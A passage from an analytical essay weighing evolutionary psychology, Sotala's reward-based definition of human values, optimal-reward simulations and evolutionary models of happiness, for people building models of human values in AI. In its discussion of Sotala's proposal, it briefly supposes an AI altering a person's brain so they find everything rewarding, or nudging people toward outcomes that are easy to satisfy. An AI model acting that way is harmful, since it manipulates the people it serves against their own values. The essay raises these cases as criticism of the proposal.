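Reading illustrates why descent matters. In a reply on ProSocial World, Hagen imagines a world where everyone can read and nobody remembers a time before writing. Psychologists there would find reading complex, useful and universal, and might wrongly conclude that it is an adaptation. People in that world read alike only because they had similar lessons. Two minds thousands of years apart could also resemble each other because of similar experiences.

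For the fourth premise, Smith reviews biologists' usual methods. Thoughts leave no clear traces in the fossil record. Many experiments biologists run on other species would be unethical or impossible on humans. Our nearest living relatives are not very close, and the relevant behaviour often differs between species. Biologists can also model mathematically which design would have left the most descendants, but Smith thinks this rarely works for hypothetical mental mechanisms, because the same mechanism can lead to many behaviours. Maung (2024), in *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry*, contrasts this with the vertebrate heart. There are fossils of ancient hearts, related species have hearts, and models show that hearts with certain properties pump blood more efficiently.

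Smith also argues that we can't infer that selection produced a particular mechanism just from a problem our ancestors faced, because the problem alone doesn't determine how many mechanisms there are or what each one does. For example, our ancestors had to escape predators, but this problem can be divided into escaping snakes and escaping leopards, and escaping leopards can be divided into noticing them, choosing a direction and running.

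Her critics mostly attack the fourth premise. Hagen accepts the conditions in the first three but points out that Smith considers it highly plausible that the eye-blink reflex evolved to protect the eye. Her evidence includes the presence of the reflex in mammals in general, and in birds. There is no fossil evidence of the reflex, and she doesn't ask anyone to identify the genes responsible. If comparison with other species is good enough evidence for blinking, it could also be good enough for a mother's attachment to her baby.

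The biologist Jerry Coyne argues in *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020) that Smith's standard would also rule out ordinary evolutionary biology. Biologists draw up family trees of species without a complete set of fossils. They look for the best explanation of the evidence they have and become more confident in it as its predictions succeed.

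The dispute depends on what "show" means in Smith's argument. If researchers need separate, direct evidence for each condition, the fourth premise is true, but the blink reflex also fails the test. If they can support all the conditions together, by finding that an adaptation explains the evidence better than any alternative, the fourth premise is false as a general claim. Smith hasn't proved that evolutionary psychology is impossible, but her argument raises a serious difficulty, which is worse for some traits than for others.

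Claims about ancestral function are hardest to confirm for traits found only in humans. Hagen concedes that comparison with other species can't establish that our ancestors had language, as it can establish that they blinked. Genetic evidence may eventually help. Rare mutations in a gene called FOXP2 disrupt language development, and DNA that regulates this gene changed unusually fast in the human lineage. But genes usually have several effects, so selection may have favoured these changes for reasons unrelated to language. Hagen calls this evidence suggestive at best.

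That leaves evidence of design, which Hagen considers the most important kind. However, learning can also produce behaviour that suits a problem well. Burglars can become expert at opening locks, for example, although natural selection did not shape them for it. Design evidence is therefore most persuasive when learning would have produced different behaviour. For instance, people treat paternal half-siblings much like step-siblings, despite knowing that they are related, which would be odd if people were just following what they were taught about families. But beliefs have some effect on generosity to siblings, so this case is not decisive.

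Costello and colleagues answer the objection that behaviour doesn't fossilise by comparing evolutionary psychology to cosmology, which also studies events that nobody saw. The comparison is reasonable up to a point. It shows that scientists can study unobserved events, but the amount of evidence such events leave varies widely, and some leave almost none.

### The case of sexual jealousy

Smith uses the example of jealousy, which is also one of the field's showpieces. The hypothesis starts from the fact that a man can't be certain that his partner's child is his, while a woman knows the child is hers. An ancestral man whose partner was sexually unfaithful could end up raising another man's child, while the greater danger for an ancestral woman was that her partner would fall in love with someone else and stop providing for her children. The hypothesis therefore predicts that men will be relatively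 more upset by sexual infidelity, and women by emotional infidelity.

In 1992 the psychologist David Buss and colleagues asked American students whether they would be more distressed by their partner having passionate sex with someone else or forming a deep emotional attachment to someone else. Sixty percent of the men chose sexual infidelity, compared with 17% of the women.

The philosopher David Buller challenged this interpretation in his book *Adapting Minds* (2005). The hypothesis concerns a difference between the sexes, so it is consistent with 40% of the men choosing emotional infidelity. But the difference was smaller in Germany and the Netherlands than in the United States, which suggests that culture has a substantial effect. More importantly, Buller offered another explanation, that men and women may have the same evolved tendency to be jealous of whatever threatens their relationship,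 but different beliefs about which kinds of infidelity are threatening. If people learn that men often have sex without love, a man's affair will seem less of a threat than a woman's.

The psychologists David DeSteno and Peter Salovey had proposed a related explanation in 1996. To illustrate it with invented probabilities, suppose everyone finds sexual and emotional infidelity equally bad, at 1 unit each, and expects that one may come with the other.

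| | Chance that love also means sex | Chance that sex also means love | Distress at emotional infidelity | Distress at sexual infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman thinking about her male partner | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| A man thinking about his female partner | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The woman chooses emotional infidelity and the man sexual infidelity, as the evolutionary hypothesis predicts, although their jealousy works in exactly the same way.

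Later research has confirmed a difference between the sexes. A 2012 meta-analysis by Brad Sagarin and colleagues combined dozens of samples in which people rated their distress on a scale. It found a reliable but small difference in the predicted direction, about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a randomly chosen man would lean further towards sexual jealousy than a randomly chosen woman only about 57% of the time. On the same assumption, the 1992 percentages imply a difference of more than one standard deviation. Part of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from the question format, because people tend to rate both kinds of infidelity as very upsetting, which leaves little room for a difference on a scale.

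Costello and colleagues list the sex difference in jealousy among the field's strongly supported hypotheses. The difference has been found repeatedly, but Buller's explanation also predicts it, so repeating the survey does little to decide between his explanation and theirs. They also note that sexual jealousy tends to emerge in adolescence, when people become able to reproduce, but that is also when people start having relationships and learning what to expect from them.

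A better test would examine cases in which the explanations make different predictions. Coyne mentions Matthew Cobb's suggestion to study societies in which people don't connect sex with reproduction. If men there were still especially sensitive to sexual infidelity, conscious worries about paternity couldn't be the reason. Even this test wouldn't rule out Buller's explanation unless researchers also measured what people believed about sex and love.

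### Specialised mechanisms and the ancestral environment

Tooby, Cosmides and many of their colleagues hold views about the mind that other evolutionary researchers reject. *Sense and Nonsense*, a survey of evolutionary approaches to human behaviour, reports that many anthropologists and behavioural ecologists have been keen to distance themselves from this school. So a reader can doubt the school's theory of the mind without doubting that evolution shaped human psychology.

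The most disputed view is massive modularity, the idea that the mind consists of many special-purpose programs, or modules, with no general-purpose system in charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* describes several arguments for it. One is that the body has specialised organs, such as hearts that pump and livers that detoxify, but no general-purpose organ, so the mind should have specialised parts too. Buller replies that the immune system is general but produces specific antibodies for a huge variety of infections. Learning from other people could work similarly, with one general ability producing specific solutions.

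Another argument is that people have too little time and information to learn everything they need from scratch. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that this is at most a reason to think that some mechanisms are innate. A general learning mechanism can also be innate. A third argument is that different problems need different kinds of solution. Richard Samuels points out that a single general reasoner with extensive specialised knowledge would also meet this need.

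These replies undermine the assumption that the mind must have a separate mechanism for every problem our ancestors faced. That assumption often makes an untested hypothesis sound convincing. The mind could still have some specialised mechanisms, and sibling detection may well be one.

Researchers also disagree about the ancestral environment. Human behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour varies with local conditions, often explain it in evolutionary terms without describing any mental mechanism. They reject the idea that all our important psychological adaptations come from one period of the past. This criticism is slightly unfair to Tooby and Cosmides, who define the ancestral environment separately for each adaptation. But the Encyclopedia also attributes to them the view that psychological mechanisms are nearly the same in everyone and no longer under selection. That is a strong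 assumption, because mental traits could have changed recently, just as selection spread the ability to digest milk in adulthood through dairying populations in the last ten thousand years.

Developmental psychobiologists are more sceptical still. They think much of human behaviour can be explained by how people develop, without specific adaptations for it. If they are right, knowing about someone's upbringing will often be more useful than knowing about their distant ancestors.

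### How much confidence should a model-builder have?

Opinions of the field as a whole are not much help. The Encyclopedia reports a broad consensus among philosophers of biology that evolutionary psychology is deeply flawed. Costello and colleagues, who work in the field, describe it as rigorous and often successful. They cite a 2016 survey in which 111 academics gave the claim that the field's theories are unfalsifiable an average rating of 2.89 on a five-point scale. They find this worrying, but the average is close to the midpoint, which suggests that academics are divided.

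The two sides agree more about individual hypotheses. Coyne defends the field against Smith, but says that much of it is untestable storytelling and that samples are often too small. Costello and colleagues accept that some hypotheses are vague, and ask for more mathematical models. A model-builder should therefore judge each hypothesis separately, by comparing how probable the evidence is under that hypothesis with how probable it is under the best rival.

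Under Bayes' rule, the odds on a hypothesis after a finding equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true and divided by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose someone thinks the evolutionary explanation of the sex difference in jealousy and Buller's alternative are equally likely. If the survey result has a probability of 0.9 under the evolutionary explanation and 0.8 under Buller's, the odds on the evolutionary explanation rise from 1 to only 1.125, and confidence in it rises from 50% to 53%.

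Now suppose someone is equally undecided about sibling detection. The finding that years together matter only when the newborn cue is missing might have a probability of 0.6 if the detector exists and 0.1 if it doesn't. Confidence would then rise from 50% to 86%. These probabilities are illustrative, and a critic could choose others, but they show why confirming one surprising prediction can raise confidence more than repeating an expected result many times.

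Confidence in a pattern should also be separate from confidence in its evolutionary explanation. An AI that predicts how people will react to infidelity can use the survey results whichever explanation is right. The explanation matters more when the AI has to predict behaviour in circumstances nobody has studied. For example, if men's jealousy depends on what they believe about women's affairs, it should change when those beliefs change, but it may not if it is a specialised response to the risk of raising another man's child.

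If a hypothesis is well supported, a model-builder can reasonably use it to shape the AI's first guesses, even about somewhat unfamiliar situations, as long as evidence about the individual can override them. A mechanism can be well established and still have only a small effect on a given person.

A merely plausible hypothesis deserves far less weight, because there are often several and they may have different implications. Maung describes three kinds of evolutionary explanation for depression: it may be a breakdown of the mechanisms that regulate sadness, a response that once stopped people from abandoning projects too hastily but no longer suits modern life, or a state that still helps people concentrate on difficult problems. An AI that adopted the first explanation might try to lift a user's low mood, while one that adopted the last might leave it alone. Until there is evidence to choose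 between them, the AI would do better to ask the user what is wrong and what would help.

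## How does Kaj Sotala get from evolutionary function to a definition of values?

Someone who doubts most hypotheses about particular adaptations can still accept that natural selection shaped what people find rewarding. Sotala's 2016 paper builds a definition of human values on this more general claim. The definition could survive even if the evolutionary explanation of jealousy turned out to be wrong, so Smith's matching problem is less of a threat to it. The argument goes roughly like this:

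1. A good theory of human psychology, including values, requires an understanding of evolutionary functions.
2. Human brains had to solve new problems in new environments, so selection could not supply all the solutions in advance.
3. Reinforcement learning, which studies how an agent can learn to collect as much reward as possible in an uncertain environment, is the general theory of that task.
4. Organisms can't observe their own inclusive fitness, so selection gave them rewards for things that used to increase it.
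5. A learner has to treat situations that lead to similar rewards as similar, so people form concepts that group situations in this way.
6. Human values are concepts that past rewards have filled with good or bad feeling.

Sotala wants a new definition because he thinks preferences can't provide one. A drug addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. People can want things without liking them. A utility function also contains no information about how a person's values will change. These complaints are still current. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls terms like "human values" notoriously imprecise, and Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports that philosophers increasingly doubt that a machine aligned with preferences is also aligned with values. But someone can share these complaints without accepting Sotala's six steps.

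The second step is hard to dispute, since people now drive cars and write software, which their distant ancestors never did. But it is slightly in tension with the first step. Sotala supports the first step by citing Tooby and Cosmides, who think the mind consists of many special-purpose programs, whereas his own picture is closer to one broad ability to learn, with rewards supplied by natural selection. This difference probably helps his argument, since it then doesn't depend on massive modularity.

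The third step is less secure. Sotala reasons that reinforcement learning describes how an agent should learn, so selection should have shaped brains to follow its principles. But selection often fails to produce the best design, so the claim depends on the evidence he cites from animal training, studies of habit and neuroscience. That evidence shows that people and animals learn from reward, but it doesn't show that they acquire everything they care about this way.

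### The reward function that maximises fitness

The fourth step has a precise version. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, ask which reward function would be best for an animal that learns. Selection acts on the results of whole lives, but the animal learns from rewards it receives moment by moment. The best reward function is therefore the one that leads to the highest fitness on average, once the animal has learned from it. A longer paper from 2010, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, expresses this as an equation, which in slightly simplified notation is:

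*r*⋆ = arg max over *r* ∈ *R* of 𝔼[*F*(*h*)], with *E* drawn from *P* and *h* drawn from ⟨*A*(*r*), *E*⟩

- *A* is the agent, including what it can perceive and how it learns.
- *r* is a reward function, and *R* is the set of reward functions the agent could have.
- *E* is an environment, and *P* gives the probability of each environment.
- *h* is the history of one life, meaning everything the agent observes and does in *E* while learning from *r*.
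- *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that life, as a single number.
- 𝔼 is the average over environments and over the luck involved in each life.
- "arg max" selects the *r* with the highest average, which is *r*⋆, the optimal reward function.

As an invented example, suppose an animal lives for 100 days and feeds on nuts, which it can crack only after 20 days of practice. Its fitness is the number of nuts it eats, at most one a day. In half of the environments, there are nuts from the animal's birth. In the other half, the nuts ripen on day 51, and until then there are only empty shells.

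An animal that finds only eating rewarding doesn't practise until there is something to eat. If nuts are available from birth, it practises for 20 days and then eats 80 nuts. If they ripen late, it practises from day 51 to day 70 and eats only 30. An animal that also enjoys playing with shells practises from birth in either environment, but it wastes a tenth of its later days on play. A third animal enjoys shells so much that it wastes half of its later days playing with them.

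| What the animal finds rewarding | Nuts from birth | Nuts from day 51 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 80 | 30 | 55 |
| Eating and a little play | 72 | 45 | 58.5 |
| Eating and a lot of play | 40 | 25 | 32.5 |

If these are the only three reward functions in *R*, the second is optimal, even though play never adds a nut directly. The result depends on *P*. If nuts were available from birth in 90% of environments, the animal that enjoys only eating would average 75 nuts and the mildly playful one 69.3. The two would average the same number if nuts were available from birth in about 65% of environments.

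A reward function based only on fitness is always one of the candidates in *R*, so by definition the optimal reward function never does worse. It does better when the agent has limitations, such as a short life or poor information. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by aiming only to maximise its descendants. On this view, it was useful for our ancestors to want food and sex for their own sake because they didn't fully understand how the world works.

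### Simulated play, thirst and curiosity

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in simulations. In one, an agent moves around a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two randomly chosen corners. To eat, it has to open a closed box and eat in the next step, before the food escapes. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes but not on its location.

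In one version, the agent lives for 20,000 steps but the boxes contain no food for the first 10,000. Opening them during this "childhood" achieves nothing at the time. These are the best reward functions the search found:

| Situation | Best overall | Best based only on fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
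| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Under the best overall function, opening a box raises a hungry agent's reward from −0.05 to −0.01, so agents "played" with the boxes in childhood and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with the fitness-based function only began learning that boxes lead to food at step 10,000. They also tended to wait beside one box until it closed, while the playful agents ran between the two boxes and ate from both. Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents had lower fitness because they didn't take the time to eat.

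In another simulation, Singh and colleagues gave the agent food in one corner and water in another. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and much larger ones did worse because they kept the agent from eating often enough.

The difference was largest in a foraging simulation. A worm lies at the end of one of three short corridors, and when the agent eats it, a new one appears in one of the other two. The agent can see a worm only when it is on the same square, and it wrongly assumes that its current observation contains everything relevant to what happens next. An agent rewarded only for eating kept expecting food where it had eaten before and got stuck, eating an average of 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps. An agent that moved at random ate 60.5, and the agent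 with the best reward function ate 408.7.

That best reward function was 0.147 × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/*c*), where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The agent gets 0.989 × 0.9 = 0.89 for repeating an action it last took in the same situation ten steps ago, about six times what it gets for eating. Someone who looked only at the agent's rewards might think its main purpose was to seek novelty.

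These results show that selection could make play and curiosity rewarding, but not that it did so in humans. The researchers allowed rewards to depend on whether boxes were open so that the search could find a reward for playing with them. They also chose the rate at which boxes close so that running between them would usually be worthwhile. An exhaustive search can find a good reward function that natural selection would miss. But Singh and colleagues and Sotala need selection only to favour reward functions closer to the optimum, not to reach it.

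The simulations also show how hard it would be to work out people's rewards from evolutionary theory. When Singh and colleagues put food in the boxes throughout the agent's life, the best reward function gave a hungry agent a bonus of 0.12 or 0.25 for opening a box, depending on the state of the other box. In the version with a childhood, the bonus was only 0.04. Someone reasoning informally about the benefits of play might well have guessed the opposite. The optimal reward function depends on the details of the environments and the agent's learning method, and nobody knows either in comparable detail for our ancestors.

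### From rewards to values

The fifth step concerns what a person learns within one lifetime. In the simulations, the search over reward functions captured what all the environments had in common, such as food being in boxes. Each agent then had to learn where the boxes were in its own environment. Sotala thinks human concepts come partly from this second kind of learning, because it is useful to have a single concept for several situations that can lead to the same reward.

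His evidence comes from a DeepMind system that learned to play 49 Atari games. When researchers examined how it represented Space Invaders, they found that screens with similar expected rewards tended to be close together, even if some of them looked different. This is unsurprising, because the network's only feedback was the game score. People also have many concepts, such as "triangle" or "Tuesday", that don't group situations by reward. So the evidence makes it plausible that some human concepts group situations by reward, but doesn't show that our values do.

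In the last step, Sotala adds that people value these concepts, and the situations associated with them, for their own sake. This goes further than the idea of a value function, which only forecasts reward. The hungry woman gave standing at her front door a value of 10 only because she expected soup. If there is never any soup again, a reinforcement learner in her position will stop valuing the door. If each evening without soup reduces its estimate by a tenth, the door's value falls from 10 to about 3.5 after ten evenings and 1.2 after twenty.

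People's deeper values don't seem to fade like this. According to *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Sotala's view is that we come to value such states inherently, rather than just as a means to reward. Sotala's paper likewise distinguishes intrinsic values, which survive if the original reward disappears, from instrumental ones, which don't. But it doesn't explain how an instrumental value becomes intrinsic. Without such an explanation, the definition can't distinguish the woman's love for her daughter from her fondness for the front door.

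Sotala also suggests that feelings encode at least part of the value function. In one study, high-school students' feelings about images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. In another, people's feelings about nuclear power predicted whether they supported it, independently of their general worldview. However, these correlations would also exist if people felt good about things because they had already decided to support them.

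The way fear spreads is better evidence. Someone afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any situation in which a friend might suggest the zoo. A reinforcement learner similarly updates its estimates by working back from a bad outcome to the states that tend to precede it.

Sotala cites a 2009 study of rats by Tindell and colleagues as evidence. Rats normally dislike and avoid intensely salty tastes. When they are short of salt, they start to like and want it, and the wanting appears before they have tasted salt in that state. Sotala takes this to show that the brain recalculates feeling and wanting according to the body's needs, as we would expect if feeling and wanting encode a value function.

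But this fits poorly with a definition based on rewards already received. The rats had found intense salt unpleasant, so a learner that relied on past rewards would keep avoiding it. A value function can take the body's condition into account, but the rats had never learned what salt was like when they needed it. Their brains presumably combined their memory of the salt with an evolved response to salt deprivation. If so, the study supports the definition of values less than it supports the idea that selection shaped rewards.

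The finding also complicates Sotala's decision to focus on liking. His preliminary conjecture is that the things we like are closer to what matters to us than the things we merely want, which may be compulsions. But the salt-deprived rat wants something it needs and has no experience of liking.

Emotions help explain how people can respond to situations they have never met. According to appraisal theories, a person feels sad when they judge that they have permanently lost something they value, such as a parent or a favourite possession. These losses have little in common physically, but they produce the same emotion. Sotala proposes that natural selection made emotions rewarding or unpleasant so that a learner could use them as feedback on how things were going. In a simulation by Marinier and Laird, an agent with simple emotions learned faster than one that received feedback only when it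 reached its goal. Sotala also counts moral intuitions, as described by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, among the sources of feeling.

### How much depends on evolution?

Much of Sotala's account does not depend on its evolutionary starting point. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises a theory by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner based on neuroscience and reinforcement learning. When a person sees a friend smile, for example, the brain's reward system becomes active and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet up. Over time, many such events produce "shards", which are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. In this theory, a person's values are these shards. Like Sotala's account, it traces values to past rewards, but it starts from how the brain learns now.

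The mathematics doesn't depend on natural selection either. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, use the same kind of optimisation with a designer's goals in place of fitness. A limited learner can often achieve a goal better if it gets rewards for other things too. For example, an engineer who wants a robot to clean a house may do better by rewarding it for exploring as well as for cleaning.

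The evolutionary premise more clearly helps explain curiosity and play. According to the psychologist Clark Hull's influential drive theory, animals explore because they have learned that exploration leads to food or other things their bodies need. Experiments contradicted this. Under some conditions, hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring helps them meet their needs. A learned reward also stops being rewarding unless it continues to predict something the animal needs, but exploration stays rewarding.

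Singh and colleagues conclude that exploration is rewarding in itself because it contributed to our ancestors' reproductive success. In their view, eating and sex are also just predictors of reproductive success, although they are more directly connected to it than childhood play is.

But psychologists had already found from experiments that play was rewarding in itself. The evolutionary account explains this finding, but someone building a model of values could include curiosity without knowing the explanation. Learning theory offers another explanation. An earlier paper with the same title, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004), treats such behaviour as a way to build up reusable skills. This explains why play is useful but leaves open why animals enjoy it, which selection helps to explain.

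The evolutionary account would be more useful if it predicted rewards that nobody had noticed yet. It might predict, for instance, that play is more rewarding in species whose adults depend on skills that take years to learn, which biologists could test by comparing species. Sotala's paper makes no such prediction.

The word "function" is one reason the first step can seem more important than it is. In *Desiderata for a model of human values* (2015), Sotala wrote that a good model should be "functional", meaning that it should explain how values affect and drive behaviour. He wanted programmers to be able to simulate agents with similar values and see whether they behaved as expected. This requirement concerns the causal role of values, so a model could meet it fully without containing any information about our ancestors.

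The 2016 paper begins with evolutionary functions instead. But after asserting that psychology needs them, Sotala says we need to understand the "computational role" of values in the tasks human brains have had to perform. That phrase could refer to the past or the present. The argument for starting with evolutionary functions supports studying what fear, for example, did for our ancestors, while the final definition of values depends only on the fear people feel now and what they have learned from it.

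### Sotala's criteria and his own verdict

The 2015 list contained eight criteria. The most important was that the model should be useful for building AI that acts in people's interests, and Sotala thought that the others were arguably special cases of this one. The list in the 2016 paper also has eight, but he replaced usefulness and the "functional" requirement with two new criteria, that the model should allow for differences between people and that it should be able to represent every kind of value. Usefulness became the standard behind the second half of the list. Evolutionary psychology appears in both lists only as one of several fields with which a model should fit. The 2016 paper ends with his evaluation of the proposal:

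| Criterion | Sotala's verdict |
|---|---|
| Psychologically realistic | It draws on psychological research but leaves out less emotional moral reasoning and much of neuroscience |
| Compatible with individual variation | Yes, because different things can reward different people |
| Testable | It is not yet specific enough to make new predictions |
| Integrated with existing theories | Moderately, but it doesn't yet cover sociology, for example |
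| Able to represent all values | Yes, because any concept can be a value |
| Able to model inner conflict | Only partly |
| Able to model changing values | Yes, because the value function is always changing |
| Able to extend values to new situations | There is a possible method |

Sotala says that he added this assessment after an anonymous reviewer pointed out that the paper had no evaluation. He says the model would have failed to predict the known finding that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements in moral dilemmas. He also acknowledges that the brain may contain several reinforcement learning mechanisms, in which case it may not have a single value function for feelings to encode.

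The most serious problem is that the model makes no new predictions, and this is connected to some of its apparent successes. If any concept can be a value and any difference between people can be a difference in rewards, almost nothing a person cared about would be evidence against the model. Sotala makes the same complaint about a 2015 proposal by Can Eren Sezener, which equates a person's values with the reward function that best explains their actions, giving simpler functions more weight. That proposal can also represent almost any value, and Sotala judges it too general to make new predictions.

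In Sotala's method for judging new situations, an AI would first learn what a person finds rewarding, then map their concepts and the feelings attached to them. It would then estimate how much reward the person would get from living in the new situation. In the landowner example, the AI could predict how much the landowners would mind having aircraft overhead, instead of relying on their claim to own the sky.

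An AI that followed this method too literally might alter a person's brain so that they found everything rewarding. Sotala therefore proposes that the AI should also check whether the person, given their current values, would approve of what it was about to do. If they wouldn't approve of having their brain altered, the AI would not do it. This seems sensible, but it means that predicted reward isn't the final standard, since the AI can reject a rewarding outcome that conflicts with the person's current values. It therefore needs a way to identify those values other than by predicting future reward alone.

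Inner conflict raises a similar difficulty. Sotala expects an AI to predict how a person would settle a conflict if they considered it from different angles until one side felt right. He accepts that the outcome may depend on the order in which the person thinks about their dilemmas. The AI might then nudge them towards whichever outcome was easiest to satisfy, if their existing values allowed this.

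*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* takes another approach to new situations, using neither evolution nor a theory of reward. It proposes that an AI can infer some of a person's values from their other values, because human values have a rational structure. If someone wants to sleep safely and knows that scorpions sting, the AI can infer that they don't want one in the bedroom. A definition based on past rewards can't easily explain this value in someone who has never been near a scorpion, although Sotala could reply that they have learned to fear other dangerous animals.

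### Later revisions

In the 2016 paper, Sotala wrote that evolution selects for the traits with the highest inclusive fitness. He revised this description in his 2023 essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, where he argues that selection favours particular traits, which change with circumstances, and that fitness measures how strongly selection favours them.

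His example is a breeder who wants pale moths and starts with 100 moths, which carry 120 copies of the pale version of a colour gene and 80 of the dark version. All the moths with two pale copies breed, along with three-quarters of those with one and half of those with none. If each breeding moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs, these contain 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones. Dividing by the original numbers gives a fitness of 45 for the pale version and 32.5 for the dark one. The breeder was selecting for colour, and the fitness figures only measure the strength of that selection.

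A commenter replied that nature is different. When soot from factories darkened English cities, dark moths became more common because birds found them harder to see, and when the air cleared, pale moths returned. Survival and reproduction explain both changes, so it is reasonable to say that selection favoured survival and reproduction throughout. This is a good reply, but the disagreement makes little difference to Sotala's definition of values, because both sides agree that selection left people with many desires and that fitness isn't one of them.

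The essay also describes traits whose success depends on how many others have them, which are harder to reconcile with an optimal reward function. A bush that evolves a trunk can shade its neighbours, but once every plant has a trunk, they all spend energy on wood and produce less fruit. Human rewards may be similar. A strong desire for status might have been an advantage among people who cared little about it, but not among equally ambitious rivals. The equation assumes that the probabilities of the environments don't depend on the agent's reward function. This assumption fails if other people are part of the environment and their rewards are evolving too, and selection then needn't move towards any single best reward function.

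Sotala also questions the usual lesson from contraception. The desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because babies die without care. Parents have long limited their families in other ways. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Foragers generally have fewer children than farmers, because their children are a burden for many years, while farmers can put theirs to work. Sotala concludes that people still have the desires selection gave them, including a desire for children, and that learning and culture determine how much weight each desire gets.

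This is plausible, and it explains why some people are devoted parents while others prefer to have no children. But Sotala describes the weighting as very complicated and doesn't specify how it works. Until someone specifies it, the account is compatible with almost any family size, so it has the same weakness as the 2016 model.

*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, another of his essays from 2023, tries to explain something the original definition didn't: how one person comes to value what another person wants. Sotala observes that people constantly predict each other's wishes. Two people about to carry a table, for instance, can often tell without speaking who should take which end. He suggests that caring about someone combines this ability with a reward for the thought of that person getting what they want. For example, he doesn't collect dolls, but he enjoys the thought of a friend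 adding to her collection.

Evolution has a smaller role here than in 2016. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* accepts that our ancestors' circumstances shaped the rules for when we feel kindness rather than envy or fear. But it holds that the basic motive is simple, and that any intelligence able to cooperate with others already has most of what the motive requires. An AI could then have the motive without the human rules that suppress it.

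The evidence for this is thin. Much of it comes from everyday experience, and one commenter objected that kindness may feel simple only because we aren't aware of the complicated machinery behind it. Being able to predict what people want also isn't the same as caring about it, since a swindler needs to predict it as much as a friend does. Sotala also recognises the danger that an AI might care about the preferences of one person or a small group and be indifferent to everyone else.

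## Can evolutionary theory predict the mathematical form of human preferences?

Sotala's definition makes no new predictions, partly because it allows any concept to be a value. Some economists have tried to derive a more specific, testable formula by describing a problem that selection had to solve and working out which preferences would have solved it best. Two well-known results concern how happy people feel about what they get, and how they weigh their own interests against doing the right thing.

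### Why happiness might depend on expectations

*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) treats happiness as a tool for comparing options. In the paper's example, a forager has to decide where to look for fruit. She can't know exactly how much she will find, so she goes wherever she expects to be happiest with the result. The best happiness function is the one that leads her to collect the most fruit, much as Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward function as the one that leads to the highest fitness.

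Her happiness has a maximum and a minimum because her brain is finite, and she can't tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small. If her happiness had no bounds, selection could make it rise so steeply with the amount of fruit that she would notice any difference. Any happiness function that rose with the amount of fruit would do if she could detect every difference in expected happiness, however small.

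As an invented example, suppose that happiness runs from 0 to 1 and that the forager can't detect differences below 0.05. One valley yields 10 kilos of fruit on an average day and another yields 9, and the daily amounts follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 2 kilos. If happiness rises steadily from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 40 kilos, her expected happiness is 0.25 in the better valley and 0.225 in the other, a difference too small for her to detect. But if happiness jumps from 0 to 1 at 9.5 kilos, she will be happy on about 60% of days in the better valley and 40% in the other, a difference she can easily detect.

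Rayo and Becker prove that, under their assumptions, a single jump is the best possible happiness function. The smaller the differences she can detect, the closer the jump should be to the amount she can expect if she chooses well. (If extreme feelings are costly to the body, the best function is a smoother S-shaped curve.)

Now suppose a good season raises the averages to 20 and 19 kilos. If the jump stays at 9.5, the forager will be happy almost every day in either valley, and her happiness will no longer help her choose between them. The jump has to move up to about 19.5. Rayo and Becker compare this to the pupil of an eye, which opens in the dark so that the eye can distinguish faint lights.

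The jump should move to the best available forecast of what she can achieve. If conditions change gradually, a good forecast is what she achieved last time, so she will get used to both good and bad fortune. If her neighbours face the same weather, their results show how good the day was, so she will compare herself with them. In one version of the model, both effects are present and the reference point is:

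own result last time + neighbours' average now − neighbours' average last time

For example, suppose a woman and her neighbours all earn 30,000 a year, and then her neighbours' income rises to 40,000. Her reference point becomes 30,000 + 40,000 − 30,000 = 40,000, and her income falls short of it. If nothing changes the following year, her reference point returns to 30,000 + 40,000 − 40,000 = 30,000, which means she has got used to having richer neighbours.

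### Evidence on habituation and comparison

Both patterns are familiar. On the first, *Hedonic Capital* summarises research showing that people recover from bad events and get used to good ones. On the second, Rayo and Becker cite economists who argue that, once people can meet their basic needs, income affects reported happiness mainly through their position relative to others. But Rayo and Becker built the model to explain these patterns, so the patterns give it little independent support.

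The data also don't fully fit the model. In its simplest versions, average happiness is the same in every period, whatever happened earlier. But Richard Lucas and colleagues, who followed German workers for 15 years, reported in 2004 that people who had lost their jobs remained somewhat less satisfied with life on average, even after finding work again. The claim about relative income is disputed too. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers reported in 2008 that people in richer countries are more satisfied on average, with no sign that the effect stops at some level of income.

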